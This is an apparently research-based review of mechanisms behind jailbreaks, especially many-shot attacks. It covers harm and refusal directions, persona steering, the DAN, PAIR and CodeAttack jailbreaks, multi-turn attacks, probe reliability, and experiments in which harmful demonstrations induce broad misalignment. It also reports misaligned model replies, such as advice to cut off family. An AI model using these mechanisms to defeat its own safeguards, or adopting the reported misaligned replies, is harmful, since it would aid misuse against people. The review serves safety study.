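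A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal, so the test is weak evidence of what the refusal direction does. The researchers replied that this direction may be shallow and mostly bring out the words models use to refuse. The objection does not affect the result for the harm direction.

The account also holds only if weakening the harm signal reduces refusals. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), researchers removed a harm direction at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B while the models processed 200 jailbreak prompts that they would normally refuse. The refusal rate fell substantially. The researchers looked only at the first 50 tokens of each answer, so a model that began to comply and then stopped could have counted as complying.

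The narrow form of the account requires something more. The model must be able to change its view of fraud without changing its view of weapons. According to Zhao and colleagues, harm directions vary between categories more than refusal directions do. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined this variation in three small models. For each of 11 categories, they computed a harm direction v from 100 pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording. They also computed a general harm direction g, scaled to length one, from pairs that covered all the categories. Then they subtracted the general part from each category's direction:

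residual = v − (v · g)g

To test whether each category's residual represents harm or only the topic, Park and colleagues added it to harmless prompts and asked the models whether the prompts could cause harm. Two residuals had the largest effects in all three models, one for hate, harassment and violence and one for adult content. Those for fraud, malware and economic harm had little or no effect, so the models seem to represent harm in these categories mostly through the general signal. The models didn't always refuse prompts they judged harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the rate of harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the time.

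Most residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they were perpendicular to it where the researchers added them. This suggests that narrow reassessment could work by weakening one category's residual, which would then weaken the general signal for requests in that category. But Park and colleagues only added residuals to harmless prompts, whereas this mechanism would require examples to weaken a residual in harmful ones.

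### What three jailbreaks do to the two signals

If some real jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, reassessment can happen outside the laboratory. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for successful prompts from DAN and PAIR, the persona and rewording jailbreaks mentioned earlier, and from CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. They also measured the signals while the model was writing its answer, using new directions taken from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The new harm direction is the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the new refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

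| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B, reading the prompt | Qwen-2.5-7B, reading the prompt | Harm signal during the answer, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Harm high, refusal suppressed | Both fairly high, close to ordinary harmful requests | High, as in other harmful answers |
| PAIR (rewording) | Harm below the level of harmless prompts, refusal active | Both moderate to high | High, as in other harmful answers |
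| CodeAttack (disguise) | Both close to harmless prompts | Both close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

The three-way split is clear only in Llama. It held there across many layers, so it doesn't depend on the layer that Chua and colleagues highlighted. In Qwen, the persona and the rewording left both signals fairly strong, and only the disguise made a request look harmless.

CodeAttack fits harm reassessment best because the harm and refusal signals are both missing and the model complies. In Llama, PAIR pushed the harm signal below that of harmless prompts, but the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. If a lower harm signal led to compliance by switching off refusal, the refusal signal should have dropped too. Either the refusal direction doesn't measure the commitment to refuse very well in reworded prompts, or something else determines whether the model complies.

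The harm signal returns during the answer. Even after PAIR, where the model hadn't registered harm in the request, it registered harm in its own answer and continued. Reassessment might therefore explain why the model starts a harmful answer, but not why it finishes it. Chua and colleagues suggest that by this point the prompt has already set the course of the answer. But they measured each jailbreak's signal at the token where it peaked, which may make the recovery look stronger than it is.

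Examples could therefore still make a model reassess how harmful a request is, but the case for this rests on analogy, because Chua and colleagues didn't measure many-shot prompts. Their results may even be evidence against it. PAIR and CodeAttack change the wording of the request the model judges, whereas a many-shot prompt can leave the request unchanged. That makes it more like a persona prompt, which left the harm signal high in both models.

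### Compliance with the harm signal intact

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to reassess what is harmful. They computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. When they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, the rate rose only to 2.6%, but adding it at layer 22 instead raised the rate to 42.8%. They conclude that the model still computes a decision to refuse, but the persona prevents that decision from affecting the answer.

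Removing the persona direction at layer 20, where they had just added it, restored refusals to 96.8%, but this mostly undid the intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and refusals still recovered to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% after removing a random direction there. In Qwen2.5-7B the persona had a smaller effect, lowering refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing it in the late layers again restored them. Fewer refusals didn't always mean more harmful answers. In Llama, 42% of the answers got past the refusal and 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent.

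This shows that a model can stop refusing without reassessing harm. It can't show that examples work this way, because the method prevents the persona from affecting any layer before layer 20. A model processes the examples in a real prompt from the first layer, so they could change the harm signal much earlier, and Zhong and Li didn't measure that signal.

Training a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is a closer parallel to filling a prompt with such examples. The material is much the same, but training changes the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues report that a model trained this way learned to accept the requests but kept its internal judgment of harm. If that much training leaves harm recognition largely in place, a few dozen examples in a prompt might too. But training and prompting can change a model in different ways, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

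### Following the signal through a conversation

The direct test would hold the final request fixed, add examples one at a time, and measure the harm and refusal signals separately at each step. A limited search found no study that does this. In a similar study, Chen and colleagues found that a request moved toward the harmless region as examples accumulated, but they didn't separate the two signals.

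The closest evidence comes from attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tracked three such attacks in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They measured how often a random attack scored higher on a harm direction than a random harmless conversation. The direction separated the two better as the conversations went on, and best when the model could see the whole history. They conclude that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

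That is evidence against reassessment, but it is weaker than it seems. Husieva and Alvarez point out that the later turns of an attack usually state the harmful goal more openly, which may be enough to make the signal clearer. But in a many-shot prompt, the final request stays the same as examples are added. The direction that separated the conversations best also came from the final turns of attacks. A direction can separate two groups well even if both have moved toward the harmless end of the model's scale for single requests.

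In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that moves gradually from innocent questions to a harmful one. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns the model could see. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to label each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. The more earlier turns the model could see, the fewer tokens the probe labeled harmful, and most of the drop usually came with the first extra turn.

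This design changes only the context and keeps the examined text the same, which is close to what a test of many-shot prompts needs. The result also fits what reassessment predicts. Bullwinkel and colleagues then put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that the earlier answers no longer appeared as the model's own. The results were nearly identical, which also fits an account based on what the text conveys, whoever wrote it. But they analyzed only five conversations, in Llama-3-8B and a version of it with extra safety training. Each step of the attack also looks innocent, whereas a many-shot prompt is openly harmful from the first example.

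### Whether a probe still measures harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe on single exchanges, where it was more than 99% accurate, and then used it on long conversations. If the activations that represent harm change in a long conversation, the probe's harm scores will fall even though the model registers as much harm as before. Any attempt to measure reassessment with a fixed direction has the same problem.

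In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated ethical from unethical answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. After this short exchange, unethical answers scored on that direction as ethical ones had before. A direction for factual accuracy flipped in the same way.

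Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction had tracked the answer the situation called for, which is normally the ethical or factual one, although the change after two examples could also be read as reassessment. They therefore built a factual direction that stayed accurate on opposite day and replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or divine. Answers to general science questions kept their places along this direction, but answers about the topic of the conversation flipped. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the answers flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

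These results support the narrow form of reassessment, since the change stayed within the topic of the conversation. They also make the narrow form harder to distinguish from the general compliance account. If a harm direction flips because the model is playing a character who finds the requests acceptable, both accounts describe the same event. Stories on similar themes, presented openly as fiction, had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part.

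Persona may affect other probes too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* computed directions for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different personas, and found that both the directions and the accuracy of probes depended on the persona. A probe built for the default assistant may therefore be least accurate when examples have moved the model away from that persona.

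Other evidence suggests that a model's internal representations can be more stable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model on 30 personas and compared the original probe for true statements with a new one for each persona. The direction was largely unchanged. *Don't Ask* (2026) covers probes for well-being, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. From the second to the tenth turn of a conversation, the probes still separated high from low states in all 32 combinations of model and concept, although two of the four became somewhat less sensitive. Neither study probed for harm or used a prompt full of harmful examples.

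Probes can also err in the other direction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A many-shot prompt is full of harmful-sounding words, so a probe could keep flagging harm because of the vocabulary, even if the model no longer registered the final request as harmful. That error would bias the evidence toward the general compliance account, while a shift in the harm direction could bias it toward reassessment.

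Researchers can check for both errors. They could recompute the harm direction from prompts that already contain the examples, comparing prompts that end in harmful requests with prompts that end in harmless ones. They could also apply the original probe to a prompt that keeps the same examples but ends in a plainly harmless request. If a request for a soup recipe scored as harmful after a hundred dangerous exchanges, the score would reflect the examples rather than the request.

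## The case that the model continues a pattern, and what changes of format show

Of the three accounts, pattern continuation depends most on how the prompt presents the harmful answers. If it is correct, those answers should lose much of their effect when they aren't presented as behavior to continue.

### What models learn from ordinary examples

The first evidence that presentation matters came from harmless tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options. In six models up to the size of GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by five percentage points or less, far less than expected if the models had been learning the task from the pairs of question and answer.

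Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the questions with random sentences mostly lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models had to generate the answer directly. When Min and colleagues kept only the questions or only the answers, models scored about the same as with no examples, or worse. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of text involved, the possible answers and the format, while the ability to do the task comes from training.

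On this reading, a jailbreak prompt shows the model that answers in this prompt comply with requests, and teaches it nothing about fraud or weapons. The model can already write such answers.

The finding is less general than it first looked. Min and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of options, and they note later work in which deliberately reversed labels lowered accuracy substantially. Their largest drop in accuracy, nearly 14 points, came on financial sentences, the same kind of material on which Bigelow and colleagues later got models to adopt a swapped labeling scheme. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) summarizes later research as showing that random labels sometimes matter little, but that models can also learn new mappings from examples. The effect of layout has held up better. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that process audio and found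 that shuffling the labels did not change how often they followed the demonstrated format.

### Examples that all give the same answer

Every example in a jailbreak prompt ends in compliance, whereas random labels still vary. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) studied a harmless equivalent of the jailbreak prompt, with eight examples that all have the same answer. The main task was to decide whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. When every example was labeled "cat", five of six small models identified the dogs at most 1% of the time, and the sixth did so 12% of the time. With balanced examples, the six models scored between 51% and 86%.

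Ming Liu then checked which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favored. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, the model favored the correct answer almost every time, even after eight "cat" examples. By layer 14, it never did. The model had identified the animal as a dog, but later layers replaced that answer. If a jailbreak worked similarly, the model would still recognize the request as harmful but comply anyway, much as Zhong and Li's persona direction blocked a refusal that the model had already computed.

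The position of the examples made a large difference. A single correctly labeled dog just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt did not change it. Dai and Patel found a weaker effect of position with harmful examples, which raised compliance more when they came last.

Another test used two-word labels, "very positive" and "very negative". The models gave the opening word "very" a probability of 74% to 98% whichever label the examples favored, and separately followed the examples in choosing the second word. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the jailbreak data from Arora and colleagues, who measured only an opening phrase.

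Liu overstates the case in arguing that the results are inconsistent with Bayesian accounts because no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer and then discard it. A model that has inferred the task "always answer cat" might still recognize dogs in its middle layers without using that information. The six models were base models, which are not trained as assistants. In two assistant models, the effect was strong in plain text, but with the usual chat formatting it shrank to 18 points in one and reversed in the other. Chat models learn to refuse in that formatting, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

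### How examples become a task

Two teams showed in 2023 that a model can compress a set of examples into a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and recorded one layer's activations at the last token before the answer. They then ran the models on new questions without examples, replacing the activations at that layer with the recorded ones. The models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the vector nor the examples, they reached 10% to 20%.

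Hendel and colleagues also put examples of one task in the prompt while giving the model a vector from another. The model performed the vector's task 77% to 95% of the time. It seems to rely mostly on its summary of the examples and very little on the examples themselves.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the summary to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They ran GPT-J on prompts with shuffled answers and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts. The ten heads, out of 448, that did most to restore the right answer define the function vector for a task t:

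v_t = Σ ā_t

where ā_t is a head's average output on prompts for task t, and the sum runs over the ten heads. Adding this vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks. In 20 other layouts, it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. A task learned in one format can therefore work in another, which suggests that format matters more when the model is forming the task than when it is carrying it out.

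A function vector can also have effects beyond the task in the examples. The vector for translating single English words into French sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of the sentence too. If harmful examples create a vector for compliance, that vector might also make the model comply with kinds of harmful requests that the examples didn't include.

More recent work has examined how the vector forms. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that each example contributes a vector of its own, and that the total is close to a weighted sum:

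v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In Gemma-2-2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the actual vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The model gave more weight to examples that made the task unambiguous than to those that resembled the final question. In one set of prompts, the unambiguous examples received 32% of the attention when the model processed each example separately, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones.

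If harmful examples combine in this way, an example about fraud could raise the chance that the model complies with a weapons request as much as an example about weapons would. But this holds only if the model extracts the task "comply" rather than "comply with requests about fraud".

The vector is active only at certain moments. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that after the first example, a simple classifier could identify the task from almost any formatting token in the prompt. But only the activations just before an answer could transfer the task to a new prompt. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, these activations became more effective with more examples. When a task had several distinct parts, they often enabled the model to do only the first.

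This may be one reason why an open space for an answer might matter more than harmful text elsewhere in a prompt. It may not explain long harmful answers, though, because the effect of a vector can fade as the model writes.

Pattern continuation may involve more than simple copying. Models do contain attention heads, called induction heads, that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. But *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt which found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on the function vector heads.

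*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that, in small models trained on artificial sequences, task vectors represent the probabilities that Bayes' theorem would assign to the possible tasks. Continuing a pattern and inferring a character may therefore be more similar than they sound. None of these experiments used harmful examples, and most of the tasks had one-word answers.

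### The same harmful answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu and colleagues, a different team from Ming Liu's, tested the account most directly. They kept a set of harmful answers fixed and changed only how the prompt presented them. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the user question that prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for the reply. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the original questions.

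They drew ten sets of eight answers from a collection of reckless financial advice, and ten more from one of reckless advice about extreme sports. After each set, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions on other topics, such as its wishes or its views on philosophy. Claude Opus 4.8 graded every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

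After the financial demonstrations, about 31% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after the documents, a difference of 30.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 41). For sports, the figures were about 32% and 0.8%, a difference of 31.6 points (roughly 22 to 42). In both domains, the rate was higher after the demonstrations for all ten sets, by 11 to 41 points for finance and 20 to 44 for sports.

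Some of the 64 questions touch on money or physical danger, where reckless advice might carry over because the subject is similar. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the analysis on the 35 questions with no connection to finance, danger, medicine, crime or people in acute distress. The misalignment rate was 28.6% after financial demonstrations and 1.1% after documents. For sports, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%. Demonstrations led to more misalignment than documents on 21 of the 35 questions for finance and 22 for sports, so the effect wasn't limited to a few odd questions.

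In a further test with new questions, one question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after it saw the demonstrations, but learning a few phrases of the language after it saw the documents. Across four layouts, the difference on the new questions ranged from 51 to 68 points, but Liu and colleagues had chosen questions likely to bring out bad traits, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

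Human raters who didn't know which version produced each reply confirmed the main result. In a sample of 320 replies, they judged 31.3% of those given after financial demonstrations to be misaligned, and none of those given after documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

### Which part of the format matters

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed the features separately, using one set of financial answers. The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. The misalignment rate was zero when the prompt labeled pairs in this layout as bad examples and 0.8% when it labeled them as other people's cases. A log of the assistant's own earlier answers produced a rate of only 3.9%. Adding an instruction to continue in the same way raised the rate to 52.3% for the log and 68.0% for the documents. The original demonstrations produced a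 rate of 37.5% without that instruction.

The document result shows that text can have this effect without looking like an assistant's answer. However, the advice in it must be bad. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with sound advice on the same topics, matched in length to within two words. This table gives the percentage of misaligned replies to the 35 unrelated questions.

| Advice in the documents | Instruction to continue | Finance | Sports |
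|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Format alone can't explain the effect, because harmful content was also necessary. In these prompts, though, harmful content had almost no effect unless the model had some cue to continue it. "Harmful" has to be read broadly, since demonstrations that only stated false beliefs also produced broad misalignment in Gemini, 16.4 points more than documents stating the same beliefs.

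The same distinction appeared when the text came from a search. Liu and colleagues had a system retrieve eight documents for each question, some harmful and some safe, and gave the model the same documents in two ways. On sports questions, the model gave unsafe advice 2.6% of the time when the prompt presented the documents as evidence and 54.5% when it presented them as behavior to follow. For finance, the rates were 1.0% and 18.8%. These questions were on the documents' topic. Unsafe behavior spread less to unrelated questions, and for finance the spread wasn't statistically significant.

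### Assistant messages and tool messages

Chat systems label each message with a role. An assistant message records what the model supposedly said earlier, and a tool message contains the output of an outside program, such as a search engine. If a model continues only its own behavior, harmful answers in assistant messages should affect it more than harmful answers in tool messages.

Liu and colleagues put the same answers in each role, with and without the instruction to continue, and measured the difference between the two effects:

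Γ = (assistant with instruction − assistant without) − (tool with instruction − tool without)

A value of zero means that the instruction works equally well in either role.

| Model and domain | Assistant: without, with | Tool: without, with | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8%, 52.4% | 0.0%, 44.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0%, 45.7% | 1.0%, 45.7% | 0.0 |
| Grok, finance | 0.0%, 35.2% | 0.0%, 1.0% | 34.3 |
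| Grok, sports | 0.0%, 19.0% | 0.0%, 1.9% | 17.1 |

Gemini followed the harmful pattern about equally whether the advice appeared in assistant or tool messages, while Grok 4.1 followed it almost only when the advice appeared in assistant messages. In one reply after assistant messages, Grok called for the immediate execution of all convicted criminals. When the same advice appeared in tool messages, it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation.

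The confidence intervals for Grok exclude zero but are wide, at 14 to 61 points for finance and 6 to 36 for sports. In a separate test, neither difference was significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. The grader also seems to have missed many bad replies. In a small sample weighted toward difficult cases, a human rater judged all 11 of the replies Gemini gave with the instruction to be misaligned, while the grader had flagged only two, so the true rates for Gemini may be higher.

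The low rates without the instruction are a problem for the simplest version of pattern continuation. When the chat history showed the assistant giving eight reckless answers, Gemini's replies to a new question were misaligned at most 4.8% of the time, even though such a history would seem to be an ideal pattern to continue. On the same 35 new questions, demonstrations written out inside a single message produced rates above 50%. The two experiments differed in other respects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Gemini doesn't automatically continue the pattern of its apparent past answers, and that something about a written-out series of examples makes it continue the pattern.

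### Models that showed no effect

Gemini was unusually susceptible. In tests on all 64 questions, Grok's replies were misaligned 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and 12.5% after false beliefs, but never after documents. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was small for false beliefs (6.2% compared with zero) and practically absent for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either version.

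The evidence for those last three models is limited, because Liu and colleagues ran only a short screening test on them, with 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% (95% confidence interval), which is roughly the size of Grok's effect. An effect as large as Gemini's is very unlikely in these models, but the test can't rule out a modest one.

The open-weight models are better evidence against a general effect. Liu and colleagues tested versions of Qwen and Mistral with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 8, 64 or 128 examples, and found no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents. Most rates were zero or close to it. The highest was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B with 128 sports examples given as demonstrations, compared with 7.7% for documents. After long runs of reckless advice, many of these models refused to answer or became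 incoherent. These results are consistent with the earlier one in which Qwen3.5-9B gave no bad medical advice after 100 exchanges of it.

A model that resists broad misalignment may still be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks. In Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B complied with harmful requests after seeing harmful examples, but the experiments did not include questions about the models' wishes or philosophy. To answer a harmful request, a model has to stop refusing, whereas to give a lonely person reckless advice, it has to make an ordinary answer worse. Liu and colleagues' results concern the second kind of change, so they bear on jailbreaks only if the two have a common cause.

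The largest effects also come from commercial models, which their developers can change without renaming them. Liu and colleagues published the outputs, but other researchers may not be able to reproduce them.

### Instruction following and character as rival explanations

Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would predict the same interaction between content and continuation. An obedient model gives whichever kind of advice it is told to imitate, harmful or safe, so the table comparing the two kinds would look the same whether or not the model has a special tendency to continue patterns.

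The comparison between plain demonstrations and documents is harder to explain this way, because neither prompt included an instruction to imitate anything. The demonstrations could still have worked as an implied instruction. People who write several worked examples and leave a blank usually want another one like them, and a model trained to do what users want may have learned this convention. If so, "following an instruction" and "continuing a pattern" are mostly different words for the same behavior. Either way, what the model classifies as harmful may not have changed.

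The evidence also partly supports the character explanation. Liu and colleagues found that a description of a reckless persona, with no examples, produced misalignment rates of 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports. A model that goes from bad investment tips to bad advice about loneliness must be picking up something more abstract than a topic or a layout, plausibly the character of a reckless adviser. On this reading, the content defines the character, and whether the model adopts it depends on the format.

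The low rates for assistant logs count against a stronger version of the character explanation, in which any evidence about how the assistant behaves shifts the model toward that behavior. A log of eight reckless answers is such evidence, but Gemini mostly didn't imitate them without a cue to continue. The low rates also count somewhat against harm reassessment. If demonstrations lead a model to treat harmful advice as acceptable, the logs should have much the same effect, because they also show the assistant giving the advice and nobody objecting. But a reply to a harmless question measures only indirectly what a model treats as acceptable, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure a harm signal.

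They looked for an internal cause in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished harmful content with a continuation cue from the other combinations, including on new questions and in a new domain. If this direction was part of the mechanism, steering against it should have reduced misalignment. The misalignment rate was 20.3% without steering and 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8% as the steering grew stronger, which was no better than with unrelated directions. Steering toward the direction didn't produce misaligned replies either. The direction correlates with the effect, but the mechanism is still unknown.

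### Format in many-shot prompts

The main experiments used eight examples, so they provide little evidence about how format affects the growth of compliance in a prompt with hundreds of examples. In the power law for many-shot jailbreaks, L(n) = C·n^(−α) + K, a change of format could alter either C, which sets the curve's starting height, or α, which sets how fast the curve falls as the number of examples n grows.

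With the illustrative values used earlier, C = 10, α = ½ and K = 0, the probability of a harmful answer reaches 29% after 64 examples. If a less effective format doubles C, the model needs 256 examples to reach the same probability. If it halves α instead, the model needs 4,096. Doubling C only gives the model a worse starting point, which four times as many examples can offset. Halving α means that the model learns much less from each example, as the pattern continuation account would predict for text that the model doesn't treat as behavior to continue.

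Liu and colleagues' results can't distinguish these cases. In Gemini, the financial effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weaker in longer prompts, the opposite of the usual many-shot curve. Separating C from α requires full learning curves for the same harmful requests in different formats, with enough examples to measure the slopes.

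## Do examples of one harm unlock another?

Anthropic ran the topic-mismatch test in 2024 because someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon usually has no examples of such help to put in a prompt. If examples about other subjects work just as well, not having matching examples won't stop them.

The test used Claude 2.0 and requests from a category called deception, which included disinformation, fake reviews and tracking people without their permission. When the examples were also about deception, the model gave harmful answers to 6% of requests after 16 examples, 37% after 64 and 73% after 205. Examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as deception examples.

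Deception was a favorable case. When Anthropic repeated the varied condition for all four of its categories, mismatched examples were less effective than matched ones in most of them, although harmful answers still became more common as the prompts grew. The evidence that narrow examples fail is weaker, because the paper shows it for only one pair of categories, discrimination and deception. The answers in those categories also differ in format. In Anthropic's published sample exchanges, the discrimination answer is a short essay defending a prejudice, while the deception answer is a numbered plan. A model shown dozens of prejudiced essays might fail to produce a plan for reasons that have little to do with the kind of harm.

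### Why variety can matter more than quantity

The table uses invented numbers for the three kinds of assistant described earlier to illustrate how a few varied examples could have more effect than many examples on one topic. One assistant refuses every harmful request, the specialist complies only on topic A, and the general helper complies with everything. Each assistant has a 0.1 probability of answering a request it normally refuses, and always answers a request it normally complies with. Each column is the prior multiplied by the probability of every example.

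| Kind of assistant | Prior | Four examples on topic A | Two on topic A, two on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000098 | 0.98 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000098 |
| Complies only on topic A | 0.015 | 0.015 × 1⁴ = 0.015 | 0.015 × 1² × 0.1² = 0.00015 |
| Complies with everything | 0.005 | 0.005 × 1⁴ = 0.005 | 0.005 × 1⁴ = 0.005 |
| Total | 1 | 0.020098 | 0.005248 |
| Final probability of "complies with everything" | 0.005 | 0.005 ÷ 0.020098 ≈ 0.25 | 0.005 ÷ 0.005248 ≈ 0.95 |

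Four examples on topic A almost eliminate the assistant that refuses everything. But they can't distinguish the specialist from the general helper, so the general helper ends up with about a quarter of the total weight however many more topic A examples follow. Two examples on other topics cut the specialist's weight by a factor of a hundred. Replacing just one of the four examples with one on another topic would raise the general helper's weight to 76%.

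After the narrow prompt, the model would comply with a request on a topic that none of the examples cover with probability 0.249 + 0.751 × 0.1, or about 32%. After the varied prompt, that probability would be about 96%. A request on topic A would succeed more than 99% of the time after the narrow prompt. Anthropic found the same order for deception, where varied examples were almost as effective as matched ones and narrow examples were much less effective.

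A fourth kind of assistant, one that complies with requests on every topic except that of the final request, could explain why varied examples fell short in the other categories. Examples about other topics fit this assistant and the general helper equally well, so if the two start out equally likely, the probability of the general helper can never exceed 50%, however varied the prompt. Such an assistant is easy to imagine, since many people would help with a petty fraud but not with a bomb. But Anthropic's mismatched curves kept rising over the range tested, so it's unclear from them whether there is a ceiling.

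As before, the result depends on whether the priors favor specialists or general helpers, and we can't determine which from the formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to real models. The full version of their law has a separate term for how well each task explains the examples of every other task, and transfer depends on those terms. To limit the number of parameters, they gave each task a single value for examples from all other tasks, so the fitted formula doesn't distinguish closely related harms from unrelated ones.

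### Experiments in which variety didn't help

Later experiments on open models found that mixing examples from several topics did not consistently work better than using a single topic. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with examples from one of six topics or from a mixture, and measured how often models complied with 50 clearly harmful requests. Harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, and in Llama models they worked better. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length matters most. They suggest their results may differ from Anthropic's because they used examples from public data sets, whereas Anthropic had a model without safety training write new ones.

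The two designs also differ in ways that weaken the contradiction. Every prompt in the topic comparison by Kim and colleagues included an instruction meant to weaken the model's safety behavior. With an innocuous instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompts approached their maximum length. When an instruction already pushes a model toward compliance, the examples can add less, whatever their topic. Each success rate also covers all 50 requests, so the result for examples on a single topic combines requests that match that topic with requests that don't.

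The effect of prompt length is harder to dismiss. In the Llama models, meaningless filler text worked about as well as harmful examples, and sometimes better. None of the three accounts predicts this, because filler doesn't show an assistant complying, give evidence about what is acceptable, or set a pattern of harmful answers. If long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, some apparent transfer between topics may be due to length.

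Dai and Patel controlled for length more closely. They fixed the total number of examples, cut each one to at most 2,000 characters, and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance rose with that share in three of their four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, so length can't explain the whole effect in those three. But their examples came from a broad pool of harmful requests, and they didn't break down the results by topic.

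Their study does include the greatest possible distance in topic, from harmless exchanges to harmful requests. Dai and Patel fitted the formula

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. A positive β₂ means that harmless exchanges make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. In the finished version of OLMo-3.1-32B, β₂ was −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. But in an earlier version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and not yet preference optimization, it was +0.09. If the logarithms are natural ones, 31 harmless exchanges would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4 in that version. The effect disappeared after preference optimization.

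So for a time, any helpful exchange made this model more likely to comply with the next request, as the strongest version of the general compliance account predicts. Training on pairs of better and worse answers seems to have taught it to be helpful without complying with harmful requests. How far compliance spreads may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model, and the 2024 results from Claude 2.0 may not hold for its successors.

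### Whether transfer shows a general disposition

If further studies confirm that varied examples unlock harms they don't mention, that would be good evidence that the model infers a rule from its examples. It would not show that the examples make the model more ready to comply in general, because the rule could belong to any of the three accounts. The calculation above gives the same result whether its three hypotheses are about kinds of assistant, settings or patterns of text. The settings could be ones in which no harmful request is acceptable, only requests on topic A are, or all of them are. The patterns could be ones in which harmful requests get refusals, get answers on topic A only, or always get answers.

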